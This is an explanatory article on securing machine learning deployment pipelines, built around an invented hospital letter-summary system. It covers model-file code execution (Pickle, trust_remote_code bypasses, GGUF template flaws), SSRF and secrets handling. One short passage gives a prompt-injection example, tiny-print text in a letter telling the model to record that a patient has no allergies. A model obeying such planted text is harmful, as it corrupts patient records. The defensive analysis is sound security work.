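# Security of machine learning deployment pipelines: untrusted input and secrets

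## How a model is put into service, and what it reads and holds

A trained machine learning model is a set of files, most of which hold long arrays of numbers. Other software must load the files into memory, pass in questions and return the answers. The deployment pipeline is this chain of programs, from the first download to the database that stores the results. Most of it is ordinary software, such as file readers, image decoders, web servers and build scripts. JFrog, which sells security tools for such software, describes the usual path in *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024). Data scientists train a model, often store it in a registry that tracks versions, and then either embed it in an application or put it on an inference server, a program that holds the model in memory and answers requests.

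An attacker with no interest in the model may still want what these programs can access. The harm they can do depends on how an outsider can use data to take over a component, and on what that component's credentials (the passwords and keys it holds) give access to.

Untrusted input is any data whose content an attacker could choose, such as a letter from a stranger, a model file from a public website or a message from another server. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program. Data on one side is untrusted, and the program treats data on the other side as safe. Validation code is meant to let data cross the line without causing harm. The line can also run between two machines or two organisations. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its edge where an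 attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out.

### A hospital and its letters

Suppose a hospital receives letters from family doctors, other clinics and patients. Some arrive on paper, which staff scan, and others arrive as email attachments. The hospital wants a short summary of each letter in the patient's record. It picks a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model is open-weight, meaning its publisher lets anyone download and run it. A small in-house program, the letter application, turns each letter into page images, sends them to the model and files the summary.

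Real hospitals have built much the same thing as this invented one. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, describe a Hungarian system that reads PDF pathology reports and fills in a table with details such as tumour stage and size. It runs the open-weight model Qwen3-VL on local servers with vLLM, a widely used inference server. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* describes running two open-weight models with vLLM on a hospital's own machines. Models designed for medicine are also available, such as the one Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) present in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*.

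The hospital runs its own model mainly for privacy, since a commercial cloud service would mean sending medical letters to another company. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) splits a model service into five layers: the supply of models, the inference software, the interface that callers see, the assembly of prompts, and the use of the output. The hospital has more to secure because it runs all five, including the first three, which the provider would run in a public cloud service.

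Running a model on local hardware also does not determine who can send data to it. Posta and colleagues designed CIDER for an air-gapped environment, one with no connection to outside networks, and all processing took place on machines the institution controlled, but users reached it through a publicly accessible web address. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) treats safe loading, the clearing of memory and the separation of users as different problems, because solving one does not solve the others. A model can load safely while old prompts stay in memory, and a helper program can write a prompt to disk after the server has wiped its own copy.

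### Download and loading

The hospital gets its model from a model hub, a site for sharing models. The open models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, are available to the public and come from publishers ranging from large laboratories to individual users. A download can include much more than the model's weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters (add-on files that change a model's behaviour), tokenizers (which cut text into the units a model reads), loading scripts and third-party packages, and treats them together as a software supply chain. According to the survey, inspection is hard because the files are large and opaque, and a repository can include code that runs at load time.

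The download program needs only an outgoing connection and disk space, but it often holds a secret, a value that grants access to whoever has it. Here the secret is a hub token, which shows that the hospital's account may download a model with restricted access. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three roles for such tokens. A fine-grained token can give access to a single named model. A read token gives access to everything the account can read, including private repositories, and a write token also allows changes to whatever the account can change. All three look alike in a configuration file, so someone reading the file can't tell how much access a thief would gain.

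Next the server has to read the files. A parser is the code that turns raw bytes into structures a program can use. For a model file, it reads a header, works out how many arrays follow and how large they are, and puts the numbers in the right places in memory. Deserialization goes further. MITRE's *CWE-502* defines it as rebuilding a program's internal objects from the bytes they were packed into for storage or transfer. In some formats, those bytes also control how the objects are rebuilt. A file in Pickle, Python's built-in format, is in effect a small program that runs when the file is loaded.

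An inference server normally loads the model file in its own process, so an attacker whose file takes over the loader gains access to everything the server can access, before any input arrives. Security engineers call this remote code execution, meaning that an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

Flaws that become public usually get a CVE identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. A typical record, NIST's *CVE-2026-27893*, describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0. Operators could set the server never to run code that came with a model, but two of vLLM's files ignored that setting for parts of some models, which made remote code execution possible. Many records also carry a CVSS score, which measures severity from 0 to 10. Under the current CVSS versions, NIST labels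 scores from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

### The inference server and the gateway

Once the model is in memory, the inference server waits for requests. vLLM's guide for operators, *Security*, shows that such a server can take in text, images, audio, embeddings (arrays of numbers that stand in for text or media), links to media files, cached files on disk, and messages from other machines that share the work. Each kind of data needs its own code to read it.

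When a letter arrives on paper, its author chooses the words and pictures, but the hospital's scanner makes the file. An email attachment lets the author choose every byte, including bytes that no legitimate program would produce. The letter application can reduce this control by redrawing each page as a fresh image before sending it on, but it then has to parse the attachment itself. The author's words still reach the model in either case. Zhou and colleagues observe that current models have no enforcement point between a developer's instructions and the text of an outside document, since both reach the model as parts of one sequence.

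If a request contains the address of an image, the server fetches the image from its own position in the network. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker exploits this by supplying an address that the server can reach and the attacker cannot. MITRE's *CWE-918* attributes the weakness to software that retrieves an address without making sure that the request goes where it should. Because the request comes from the server, it may pass a firewall that would have stopped the attacker. In the hospital, the target might be a laboratory system that has no login page because only staff are supposed to be able to connect to it. On a rented cloud machine, it is often the metadata service, an internal address where the machine looks up its own settings and, in many set-ups, temporary credentials.

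The server can read every letter in memory, use the graphics processors (GPUs) and open connections inside the hospital, so it is fair to count it as part of the hospital's trusted computing base, the set of components on which the security of everything else rests. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) urges developers to treat inference serving this way.

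The gateway sits in front of the server. Zhou and colleagues say it checks who is calling, limits how often they may call, applies content rules and counts usage for billing. The vLLM guide recommends a front server that forwards requests only to addresses on an allowlist and refuses all others, because vLLM's own API key protects only some of its addresses. An AI gateway can also route requests to outside model companies. If the hospital uses one of those companies for text without patient data, the gateway holds that company's key too, which is how gateways accumulate keys.

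### Containers, GPUs and the build system

The hospital runs its server in a container, a package that holds a program and its libraries. The operating system keeps containers apart from one another, but they usually share its kernel, the core that controls the hardware. Besides web requests, a container takes in data from the base image it is built on, which someone else published, and from any host folders the operator attaches. vLLM loads the contents of its cache folders without checking their integrity, and some of the cache formats can run code, so anyone who can write to such a folder nearly controls the server. The container also needs access to the GPU, which it gets through driver software on the host.

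Secrets usually reach a container as environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) or as small files. For example, AMD's AI Workbench stores a hub token as a secret in Kubernetes, the software that starts and supervises containers, and limits it to one project. When vLLM divides a model over several machines using the Ray framework, it can copy the main process's environment variables to every worker machine. It excludes only a few technical variables and any named on a denylist. A cloud storage key that an administrator set on one machine is then copied to all of them without anyone deciding to share it.

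New versions come from the build system, which collects source code and packages, assembles a container image, tests it and publishes it to a registry from which the hospital's machines fetch their software. Machine learning adds a second kind of update. JFrog describes pipelines that watch a dataset, train a new model when the data changes, and deploy it if it passes an evaluation. The hospital's build system also uploads an adapted version of the model to a private repository on the hub, so it needs a token with write access. It handles no patient letters in normal operation, but it is powerful because the other machines run whatever it publishes.

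### Patient records

The letter application needs a database password to write each summary to the patient's record. The summary is also untrusted, because the letter's author influenced it. CIDER addresses part of this problem by requiring the model to use a fixed output structure and then checking the result. If the format is wrong, the system prompts the model again, up to three times, and then skips the document. This check does not detect false information in a correctly formatted answer.

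Records also leave traces outside the database. CIDER deleted uploads from temporary storage after processing and did not log the text of the reports. It did log filenames, and it can group a patient's documents by a prefix in those names. If a hospital uses patient numbers as prefixes, the logs show whose reports went through the system.

The hospital's whole pipeline looks like this:

| Step | What comes in | Who could have chosen it | What the component can do | Secrets it holds |
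|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the hub | Weights, settings, tokenizer, adapters, loading scripts | The model's publisher, or anyone in control of the publisher's account | Connect to the internet; write to the model folder | Hub token |
| Loading | The downloaded files | The same people, and anyone who can write to the model folder | Everything the inference server can do | All of the server's secrets |
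| Inference server | Prompts, page images, media links, cached files, messages from other machines | Authors of letters, staff, anyone who can reach its network ports | Read every letter in memory; use the GPU; open connections inside the hospital | Its own API key; often the hub token |
| Gateway | All requests to the model, and the replies | Staff, authors of letters, anyone who can reach its address | Read, alter and forward every request | The server's API key; keys for outside model companies |
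| Container and GPU | Container image, attached folders, work for the GPU | Publishers of base images and packages; anyone who can write to an attached folder | Run programs on a shared kernel; call the GPU driver | Environment variables and secret files |
| Build system | Source code, packages, base images, training data | Hospital developers, package maintainers, anyone whose change the developers accept | Publish the software and models that the other machines run | Registry password, deployment keys, hub token with write access |
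| Letter application and patient records | Scans, email attachments, the model's summaries | Authors of letters, directly and through the summaries | Open attachments; read and write patient records | Database password; key to the gateway |

Suppose an attacker emails a letter that exploits a flaw in an image decoder. If the decoder runs in the inference server, the attacker gets the letters in memory but no database password. If it runs in the letter application, the attacker can reach the password, which is held in the same program. If an administrator has given the server the build system's hub token, which has write access, the attacker can also replace the hospital's own model on the hub, and the server will load the replacement at its next restart. The CVSS base score that NIST publishes for the flaw would be the same in all of these cases, because it doesn't account for the data and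 credentials that a particular hospital keeps alongside the decoder.

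## Why programs that read untrusted input are common points of attack

The hospital's image decoder is a good target for reasons that apply to most online services. A service has to read data that outsiders choose. Programs that read complicated formats contain faults, and some faults give an attacker all of the program's access. Attackers therefore have good reason to start with the programs that read outsiders' data. Each of these claims has exceptions, which matter when deciding what to protect first.

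### Services that take no files from strangers

Some machine learning systems, such as a camera that classifies what its own sensor records, read only data they collect themselves. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) accept that these closed systems are at lower risk, but not that they are free of it. An attacker can tamper with the sensor or, if the sensor sends its data to a server, work out the protocol and contact the server directly. A hospital that refused email attachments and accepted only paper would still load a model file that someone else made.

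### Faults in parsers

A parser's behaviour depends on the bytes it reads. An image decoder reads a width, a number of colours and a compression method, and each value affects what the decoder does next. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a security guideline for the code behind Google's Chrome browser, warns that such branching makes an attacker more likely to be able to trigger a bug.

Xiao and colleagues describe one such bug in OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library. A BMP image file contains a field for the number of colours in its palette. OpenCV set aside memory for 256 colours but copied in as many as that field specified, so a number above 256 made it write into neighbouring memory.

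One extra check would have prevented this, so it may seem that parser faults are only a matter of care. Language-theoretic security is a line of research which holds that for some formats, care is not enough. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, an article from 2011, treat the valid inputs of a program as a language in the mathematical sense, meaning a set of strings. The parser's job is to accept every string in the set and reject all others. How hard this is depends on how expressive the language is, which the Chomsky hierarchy ranks:

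- Regular languages need only a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Fixed-length network packets belong here.
- Context-free languages allow nesting to any depth, so the parser also needs a stack to keep track of what it has opened and not yet closed. JSON, a common format for web requests, is close to what the article recommends for exchanging complex data.
- Context-sensitive languages need a machine whose memory grows with the length of the input. The notation behind X.509 certificates, which prove a website's identity, is an example.
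- The most expressive languages need a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Here the question of validity can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The halting problem, whether a given program will ever stop, is the best-known question of this kind.

The theory explains why some input checks keep failing. Developers often try to block malicious database queries with regular expressions, patterns that can describe only regular languages. SQL, the usual query language, is not regular because it allows nesting, and after it gained recursive queries it could express any computation. Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small part of SQL that an application needs, generating a parser for it and rejecting everything else.

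A related problem arises when one program checks an input and another acts on it. No general method can determine whether two parsers accept the same inputs, except for the simpler classes of language. The article describes a certificate that listed several website names. OpenSSL, a common security library, returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two banks further down the list, and Firefox accepted it for any site.

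Checking a palette size is easy, so undecidability doesn't explain the BMP bug. The article's advice to generate parsers from a formal grammar instead of writing them by hand is more relevant to that bug, though the article acknowledges that even a provably correct parser doesn't make a whole system unexploitable. The theory is most useful for formats like Pickle, whose files can call ordinary Python functions. Predicting what an arbitrary file of this kind will do is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, so the only general remedy is to restrict what the format can express.

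### The 2017 studies of machine learning software

In 2017, two groups published the results of searching machine learning software for ordinary bugs. Both used fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it fail. Looking for such bugs was unusual at the time, and the survey *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) still found that most security research in the field concerned leaks of private data and wrong classifications.

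In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) also looked for bugs that produce a wrong answer without a crash. Their method, steered fuzzing, hides crashes in the parsing code from the fuzzing tool and adds a deliberate crash where the program's answer changes. For example, they started with a photograph in which OpenCV detected a face and made the program crash whenever it found none. After 10.1 million alterations, the tool produced an image that Google Photos displayed normally, but OpenCV drew it incorrectly and detected no face.

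The group found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur (a tool that groups malicious programs by behaviour), one in the scikit-learn library, and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to open compressed files. They could exploit six of them. Two of the OpenCV bugs and the libarchive bug received CVE identifiers because they allowed crashes or code execution. Bugs that only distorted results received none, and maintainers marked many of them as "won't fix". One such bug let a malicious file change Malheur's data about other people's files.

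Xiao and colleagues examined three frameworks, the toolkits with which developers build and run models. They counted lines of code and the outside packages that each framework relied on:

| Framework | Lines of code | Packages it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | over 887,000 | 97 |
| Caffe 1.0 | over 127,000 | 137 |
| Torch7, with OpenCV | over 590,000 | 48 |

They found dozens of flaws, 15 of which had CVE identifiers. All 15 were in the dependencies, 11 of them in OpenCV, so the total reflects that image library more than the frameworks' own code. Neither study measured how common such flaws are, since each group searched a few programs for whatever it could find. But the problem outlasted the software they tested. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities, drawing on CVE records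 and on tools that included TensorFlow, PyTorch and OpenCV.

Many faults don't let an attacker take over the program. For 12 of their 15 CVEs, Xiao and colleagues list only a crash or another denial of service as the potential threat. One flaw in NumPy, a numerical library, made a sound classifier hang on a crafted sound file. A similar flaw in the hospital's system would stop the summaries but not reveal any letters. However, the group also used a crafted image to exploit OpenCV's BMP reader through one of Caffe's sample programs and open a remote shell, a command line on the victim's machine. Standard defences can make such a takeover harder. Address randomisation, for example, puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory. Stevens and colleagues turned it off for their Malheur attack and noted that a real attacker would need another flaw to get around it.

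### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of publicly disclosed flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. VulnCheck had also added 1,363 flaws, about 1.4% of that total, to its list of those known to have been used in attacks. A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 records the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

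The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly found to be under attack, whatever their age, divided by the number of records published in the same period, as VulnCheck's half-year report explains (Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). It isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw, and it falls when more records are published, even if attackers are just as active. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months, while the number of published records rose by 45%.

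VulnCheck (2026) found a similar share for a single year's flaws, with attackers having exploited 1% of those published in 2025 by the end of that year. The lifetime share is probably higher, since some attacks begin months or years after publication. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counts far fewer exploited flaws, but that its total of 141 for January to August 2026 already exceeds its 127 for all of 2025. Attackers are therefore exploiting more flaws, even though these are a small and falling share of those published.

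The exploited flaws also tend to be in exposed software. Garrity traces a third of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 to content management systems, the software behind many public websites. Attackers also often targeted devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. This supports the claim that exposed programs attract attacks, although attacks on public websites are easier to notice. Patchstack and Wordfence, which track flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, were the first to report 90 of the 495 flaws. AI products accounted for 28 of the 495.

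In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and postpone the rest (CISA, 2026). Cornelißen lists the four questions that set the deadline: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw. By these criteria, a flaw in the hospital's public-facing gateway may be more urgent than one with a higher CVSS score on an isolated training machine.

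An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. Island's *The Chromium Security Paradox* cites a Verizon figure that 24% of breaches in 2024 began with stolen credentials. The figure is second-hand and Island sells a browser for companies, but it suggests that many attacks would still be possible even if parsers had no flaws. Attackers can also use a software flaw to steal credentials. After breaking into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, attackers collected credentials that Garrity thinks were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

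### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium's developers assume that some faults will remain, and try to limit the damage. Their guideline, which Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019, tells them to combine no more than two of the following:

- **Untrustworthy input**, which has a complicated format or comes from a source that the program can't verify.
- **An unsafe language**, such as C or C++, which lets a program write outside the memory set aside for its data.
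- **High privilege**, such as the ability to do anything that the user's account can do.

The rule focuses on memory errors because they had caused most of Chromium's serious flaws. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of its 130 public bugs rated most severe were obviously due to memory corruption.

The hospital's inference server breaks the rule if it decodes images from emails with a C++ library such as OpenCV. The images come from strangers, the library is written in an unsafe language, and the process can read every letter in memory. Writing the rest of the server in Python doesn't help, because Chromium doesn't count a safe-language wrapper around unsafe code as safe.

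The letter application has the same problem if it opens attachments with a C++ library, since it holds the database password. Chromium's guideline suggests a fix it calls normalization. A separate process without the password opens the attachment and passes on only the raw pixels and the page size. An attacker who takes over this process can send false pixels, but the letter application only has to read a very simple format. The application can then make its own image files for the inference server, which also protects the server's decoder as long as nobody else can send the server images.

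Chromium's rule doesn't cover every attack on a model loader. Chromium classes Python as memory-safe, so a Python program with full access to the server can load a stranger's Pickle file and still comply. The file can then run an attacker's commands without a memory error. Chromium also accepts cryptographic proof that the file came from a trusted organisation as satisfying the rule, which would help here if the organisation deserved the trust.

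Following the rule is difficult, and Chromium itself makes exceptions. Its network service is a large C++ program that reads complex data from anyone on the internet, and on Windows it doesn't run in a sandbox by default. Chromium calls this combination "the doom zone". Splitting the service into one process per website would limit the damage but greatly increase the number of processes. The rule has also stopped developers from shipping some features.

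### Attacks on the program and attacks on the model

The attacks described so far exploit the software around a model. Other attacks change what the model does while that software works as intended. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data. In prompt injection, text in a document acts as an instruction to the model. For example, a letter to the hospital might contain an instruction in tiny print to record that the patient has no allergies. The summary would then be wrong even though the decoder had read the page correctly.

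These attacks need different defences. A patch can fix the BMP bug, but no equivalent patch stops a language model from following instructions in a letter. A sandbox around the decoder wouldn't correct the false summary either.

An attacker can use a software bug to change a model's answer. Stevens and colleagues hid a face in a photograph by altering the file so that OpenCV rendered it incorrectly, and the attack didn't depend on what the model had learned. Xiao and colleagues point out that a memory error could let an attacker overwrite a classification result directly. Prompt injection can also lead to a software attack if another program parses the model's output.

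### What is specific to machine learning

Like machine learning pipelines, web browsers depend on many libraries and read complicated files from strangers. They also make compromises for speed, as when Chromium keeps the code that reads messages between its processes in C++. The clearest difference is that people in machine learning commonly share models in formats that can run code. A Pickle file can run commands even when its loader works as designed, whereas a photograph is dangerous only if its decoder has a bug.

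It is also hard to decide who is responsible for a fault in a machine learning project. Stevens and colleagues ask whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive, and whether OpenCV's developers should give up speed to handle invalid images that the calling program failed to filter out. Input goes unchecked if each side leaves the check to the other. Developers of inference servers have copied code from one another, so a fix in one project can leave the same flaw in others.

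The numerical code at the centre of these systems is also hard to test by fuzzing. Many fuzzing tools look for inputs that make a program run code it hasn't run before, then change those inputs to create new tests. Xiao and colleagues found that this gives little guidance with a classifier of handwritten digits, because almost every image goes through the same layers of calculation. A fuzzer can run nearly all of the classifier's code and still miss an input that causes a division by zero.

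## Model files that can run code when they are loaded

Loading a stranger's model can run the stranger's code in three ways. The model file may itself be a program, as a Pickle file is. A settings file that comes with the model may name code, which the loader then fetches or calls. Or the model file may hold only data, arranged to exploit a bug in the program that reads it. In the hospital, an attacker could use any of the three to reach the inference server's letters and keys.

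### Pickle files

Pickle can save almost any Python object and restore it later, which is why developers like it. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain how it works. A Pickle file is a list of instructions, or opcodes, for a small virtual machine that comes with Python. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, adding new values at the top and taking them off again as it needs them. Many opcodes only create simple values such as true or false. Others can use the rest of Python:

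- GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL take the name of a function or class, import it and put it on the stack.
- REDUCE calls a function from the stack with the arguments supplied and puts the result on the stack.
- NEWOBJ creates an object from a class.
- BUILD changes the attributes of an object that already exists.

When the program halts, Python takes whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded object.

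These calls exist because some objects can't be restored just by copying their contents. For such objects, a developer can give a Python class a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Saving the object writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, and loading the file calls the function. Kellas and colleagues give the example of an array class whose `__reduce__` method names a function that reads the weights from a separate file.

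The format lets a file name any function. An attacker can name `os.system`, which runs operating system commands, and supply a command as the argument. The virtual machine then follows the same steps as for the array. Loading returns only the object on top of the stack at the end, so the file can go on to build a model that works normally, and the user notices nothing. Some loaders restrict which functions a file may call. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

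A file can contain Pickle data even if its name doesn't include "Pickle". PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, puts Pickle files inside its own container format, and scikit-learn uses Pickle with extensions such as .joblib. Kellas and colleagues report that TorchScript and HDF5 files can also contain code that runs during loading.

### Custom code and `trust_remote_code`

Some models need code that the standard libraries don't include, so Hugging Face lets a model's repository supply it. A user normally loads a model by passing the repository's name to the `from_pretrained` function. The function reads a configuration file that lists the model's classes, then assembles the model. If the configuration lists a class defined in the repository, the library has to run a Python file written by the publisher.

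The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether a library may run code supplied with a model. The setting is off by default, so if a model needs such code, the library stops with an error that names the file to inspect. Turning the setting on lets the code run without restricting it, so the code can do anything the user's account can do. Leaving it off protects the user only if the library detects all outside code before running it.

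Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, found that diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, did not always notice. They work for Zafran, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities. In diffusers, the function that downloaded a repository also checked it for custom code. A later step read the files again and decided separately what to run. Anything that made the two steps disagree was a way around the check, and researchers found five such ways, which share three CVE identifiers:

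| Flaw | What the check covered | What the library then ran |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | Custom code that the user or the configuration asked for | A file in the repository named None.py |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration at the first download request | Code added before the second request |
| CVE-2026-44513, with two repositories | The file list of the model's repository | Code from another repository that the user had named |
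| CVE-2026-44513, with a local model and remote code | Nothing, because the library skipped the download function | Code from a repository that the user had named |
| CVE-2026-44513, with a local model only | Nothing, for the same reason | Custom component files stored with the model |

The None.py flaw arose when a user asked for no custom code, which left the variable for the code's name set to None, Python's empty value. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* explains that the library turned this value into text and added ".py", so it looked for a file called None.py. An attacker only had to put a file with that name in the repository. The file could also return a normal image generator, so the user would still get the pictures they expected.

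The timing flaw, CVE-2026-45804, is harder to exploit because the attacker must control a repository and change its configuration in the gap of about 0.3 seconds between a victim's two download requests. Zaban and Shani suggest switching a popular repository back and forth until a switch falls in someone's gap. If a repository gets 100,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, an average of about 0.35 of them are in the gap at any moment, so the attacker would catch roughly one victim for every three switches. With 100 such downloads a day, catching one victim would take about 3,000 switches. A user who pins a revision isn't exposed, because both requests fetch the same fixed version.

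Two of the variants of CVE-2026-44513 require the user to name the attacker's repository as a source of code. That is already risky, but a user who had left `trust_remote_code` off could reasonably expect the library to refuse. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, attributes the flaw to where the developers placed the check. Version 0.38.0 of diffusers, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zafran published the details on 27 July, so users who kept the library up to date already had the fix.

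### Two flaws in Transformers

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which developers use mostly for language models, had a similar gap. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, through three steps:

1. The library copied every field of a model's configuration file into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use.
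2. One internal field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, chose the code for attention, the calculation by which a model relates the parts of its input to one another. If the value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library treated it as a package of fast GPU code to download.
3. The library imported the package, and importing a Python package runs the code in it.

The developers had seen part of the danger. They removed the internal field when saving a configuration, and when loading one they cleaned up the public version of the field but not the internal one. The `trust_remote_code` setting didn't affect any of these steps.

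The attack worked only if the user had also installed the optional kernels package. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions over 27 weeks, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels in roughly the same period. The kernels figure is the better guide to how many installations were at risk, though it still overstates the number of machines because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security says, however, that the machines with kernels installed are often GPU servers holding valuable credentials. It rated the flaw at 9.6, and Hugging Face lowered the score to 7.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every Transformers version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security found that the attack became possible only with version 4.56.0.

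Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March 2026, which was ten days after the report by Pluto Security's count. The CVE record appeared 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability among other repairs, without giving its severity. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions. The fix blocks two internal fields by name and requires `trust_remote_code` for GPU packages from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist of permitted fields, because a denylist fails as soon as developers add another dangerous field and forget to list it.

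In June 2026, GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) recorded a more direct failure. When version 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images, it took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file. An attacker could therefore use that file to grant the permission that the user had refused. The vLLM flaw described earlier had the same effect, because two files ignored the operator's setting. Operators can't rely on this setting alone, since every new path that loads code has to apply it.

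### Settings that name a Python function

Code can also run without any Python file in the repository, if the library calls whatever function is named in the settings. Hydra, a Python library that Meta maintains, does this with its `instantiate` function, which takes the name of a Python object and some arguments, then calls that object. Developers use it to build a model from a description, for example by naming a type of layer and giving its size.

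Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three model libraries that passed settings from a downloaded model to `instantiate` without adequate checks: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Their developers used `instantiate` only to create objects from the libraries' own classes and seem to have overlooked that it accepts any function. In the settings, an attacker can name a built-in Python function that runs text as code and supply the text for it to run.

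NeMo packs the settings into an archive with the weights. Uni2TS reads them from a separate configuration file, and FlexTok can also read them from the header of the weights file. Both Uni2TS and FlexTok store their weights in safetensors, a format designed to hold only numbers and a little descriptive text. The format worked as intended, but the libraries treated the descriptive text as instructions.

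Hydra's developers responded with a denylist of dangerous function names, but such a list is hard to make complete. In Python the same function can have many names, because any module that imports it also makes it available under the module's own name. NeMo's fix, in version 2.3.2, first checks the name against an allowlist of prefixes, then looks up the object behind the name and checks that it belongs to an expected class or module. The second check rejects dangerous functions whose harmless-looking names pass the first. Salesforce and the FlexTok team also added allowlists.

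In January 2026, Unit 42 found more than 700 models in NeMo's format on Hugging Face. It thinks the NeMo flaw had existed since at least 2020. It also counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on the site use, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Those libraries may contain the same mistake, though any that give Hydra only their own settings are safe. As of December 2025, Unit 42 knew of no malicious model that used these flaws. Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sells the scanner that found the flaws.

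### Chat templates in GGUF files

GGUF is a file format that stores a language model's weights and descriptive fields together. It contains no Python code, but one of its fields can hold a chat template, which specifies how the server arranges the conversation into a single text for the model. Templates need some logic, such as a loop over the messages, so developers write them in a template language called Jinja2. Jinja2 expressions can look up the attributes of Python objects, and a chain of these lookups can lead from a harmless object to a function that runs commands. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that restricts these lookups.

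SGLang, an inference server, used the ordinary mode in one place. An advisory from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes an attack on SGLang's reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. The attacker publishes a GGUF file with a malicious template, and a victim loads it. The template contains a phrase that makes SGLang take the vulnerable code path. When a request reaches the endpoint, SGLang fills in the template and the attacker's code runs. Loading the model in a test environment would not reveal the attack unless the test also sent a request to that endpoint.

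The researcher Stuart Beck found the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, according to The Hacker News (2026). CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers and published its advisory on 20 April 2026 without a patch. Nine days later, the maintainers accepted a fix that switches to the sandboxed mode. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists 0.5.11 as the first safe version. A similar flaw affected another program, llama-cpp-python, in 2024.

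The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, which under version 3.1 is possible only if the victim doesn't have to do anything. But someone does have to load the attacker's model. The score therefore overstates the danger for the hospital, which chooses its own models, but is more accurate for a service that lets customers upload theirs.

### Memory errors in GGUF readers

An integer overflow can also make a GGUF reader set aside too little memory. The file states the dimensions of each array, and the reader multiplies them to work out how much memory the array needs. Computers usually store such results in 64 bits, which can't hold 2^64 or anything larger. If the true result is 2^64 + 4,194,304 bytes, the computer keeps only the 4,194,304, so an array of about 18 exabytes appears to need 4 megabytes. That size looks reasonable, so a check on it passes, and the program later writes beyond the memory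 it set aside.

llama.cpp, a widely used C and C++ program for running language models, had several flaws of this kind. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes one much like the example above, which could let an attacker run code. Two others concern the function that opens GGUF files. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630*, a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers an overflow that developers fixed in 2025. The fix missed some places, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* describes how an attacker could still make the function write at least 528 bytes past the end of its memory. Unlike the SGLang flaw, CVE-2026-33298 has a rating that takes account of the victim having to open the file.

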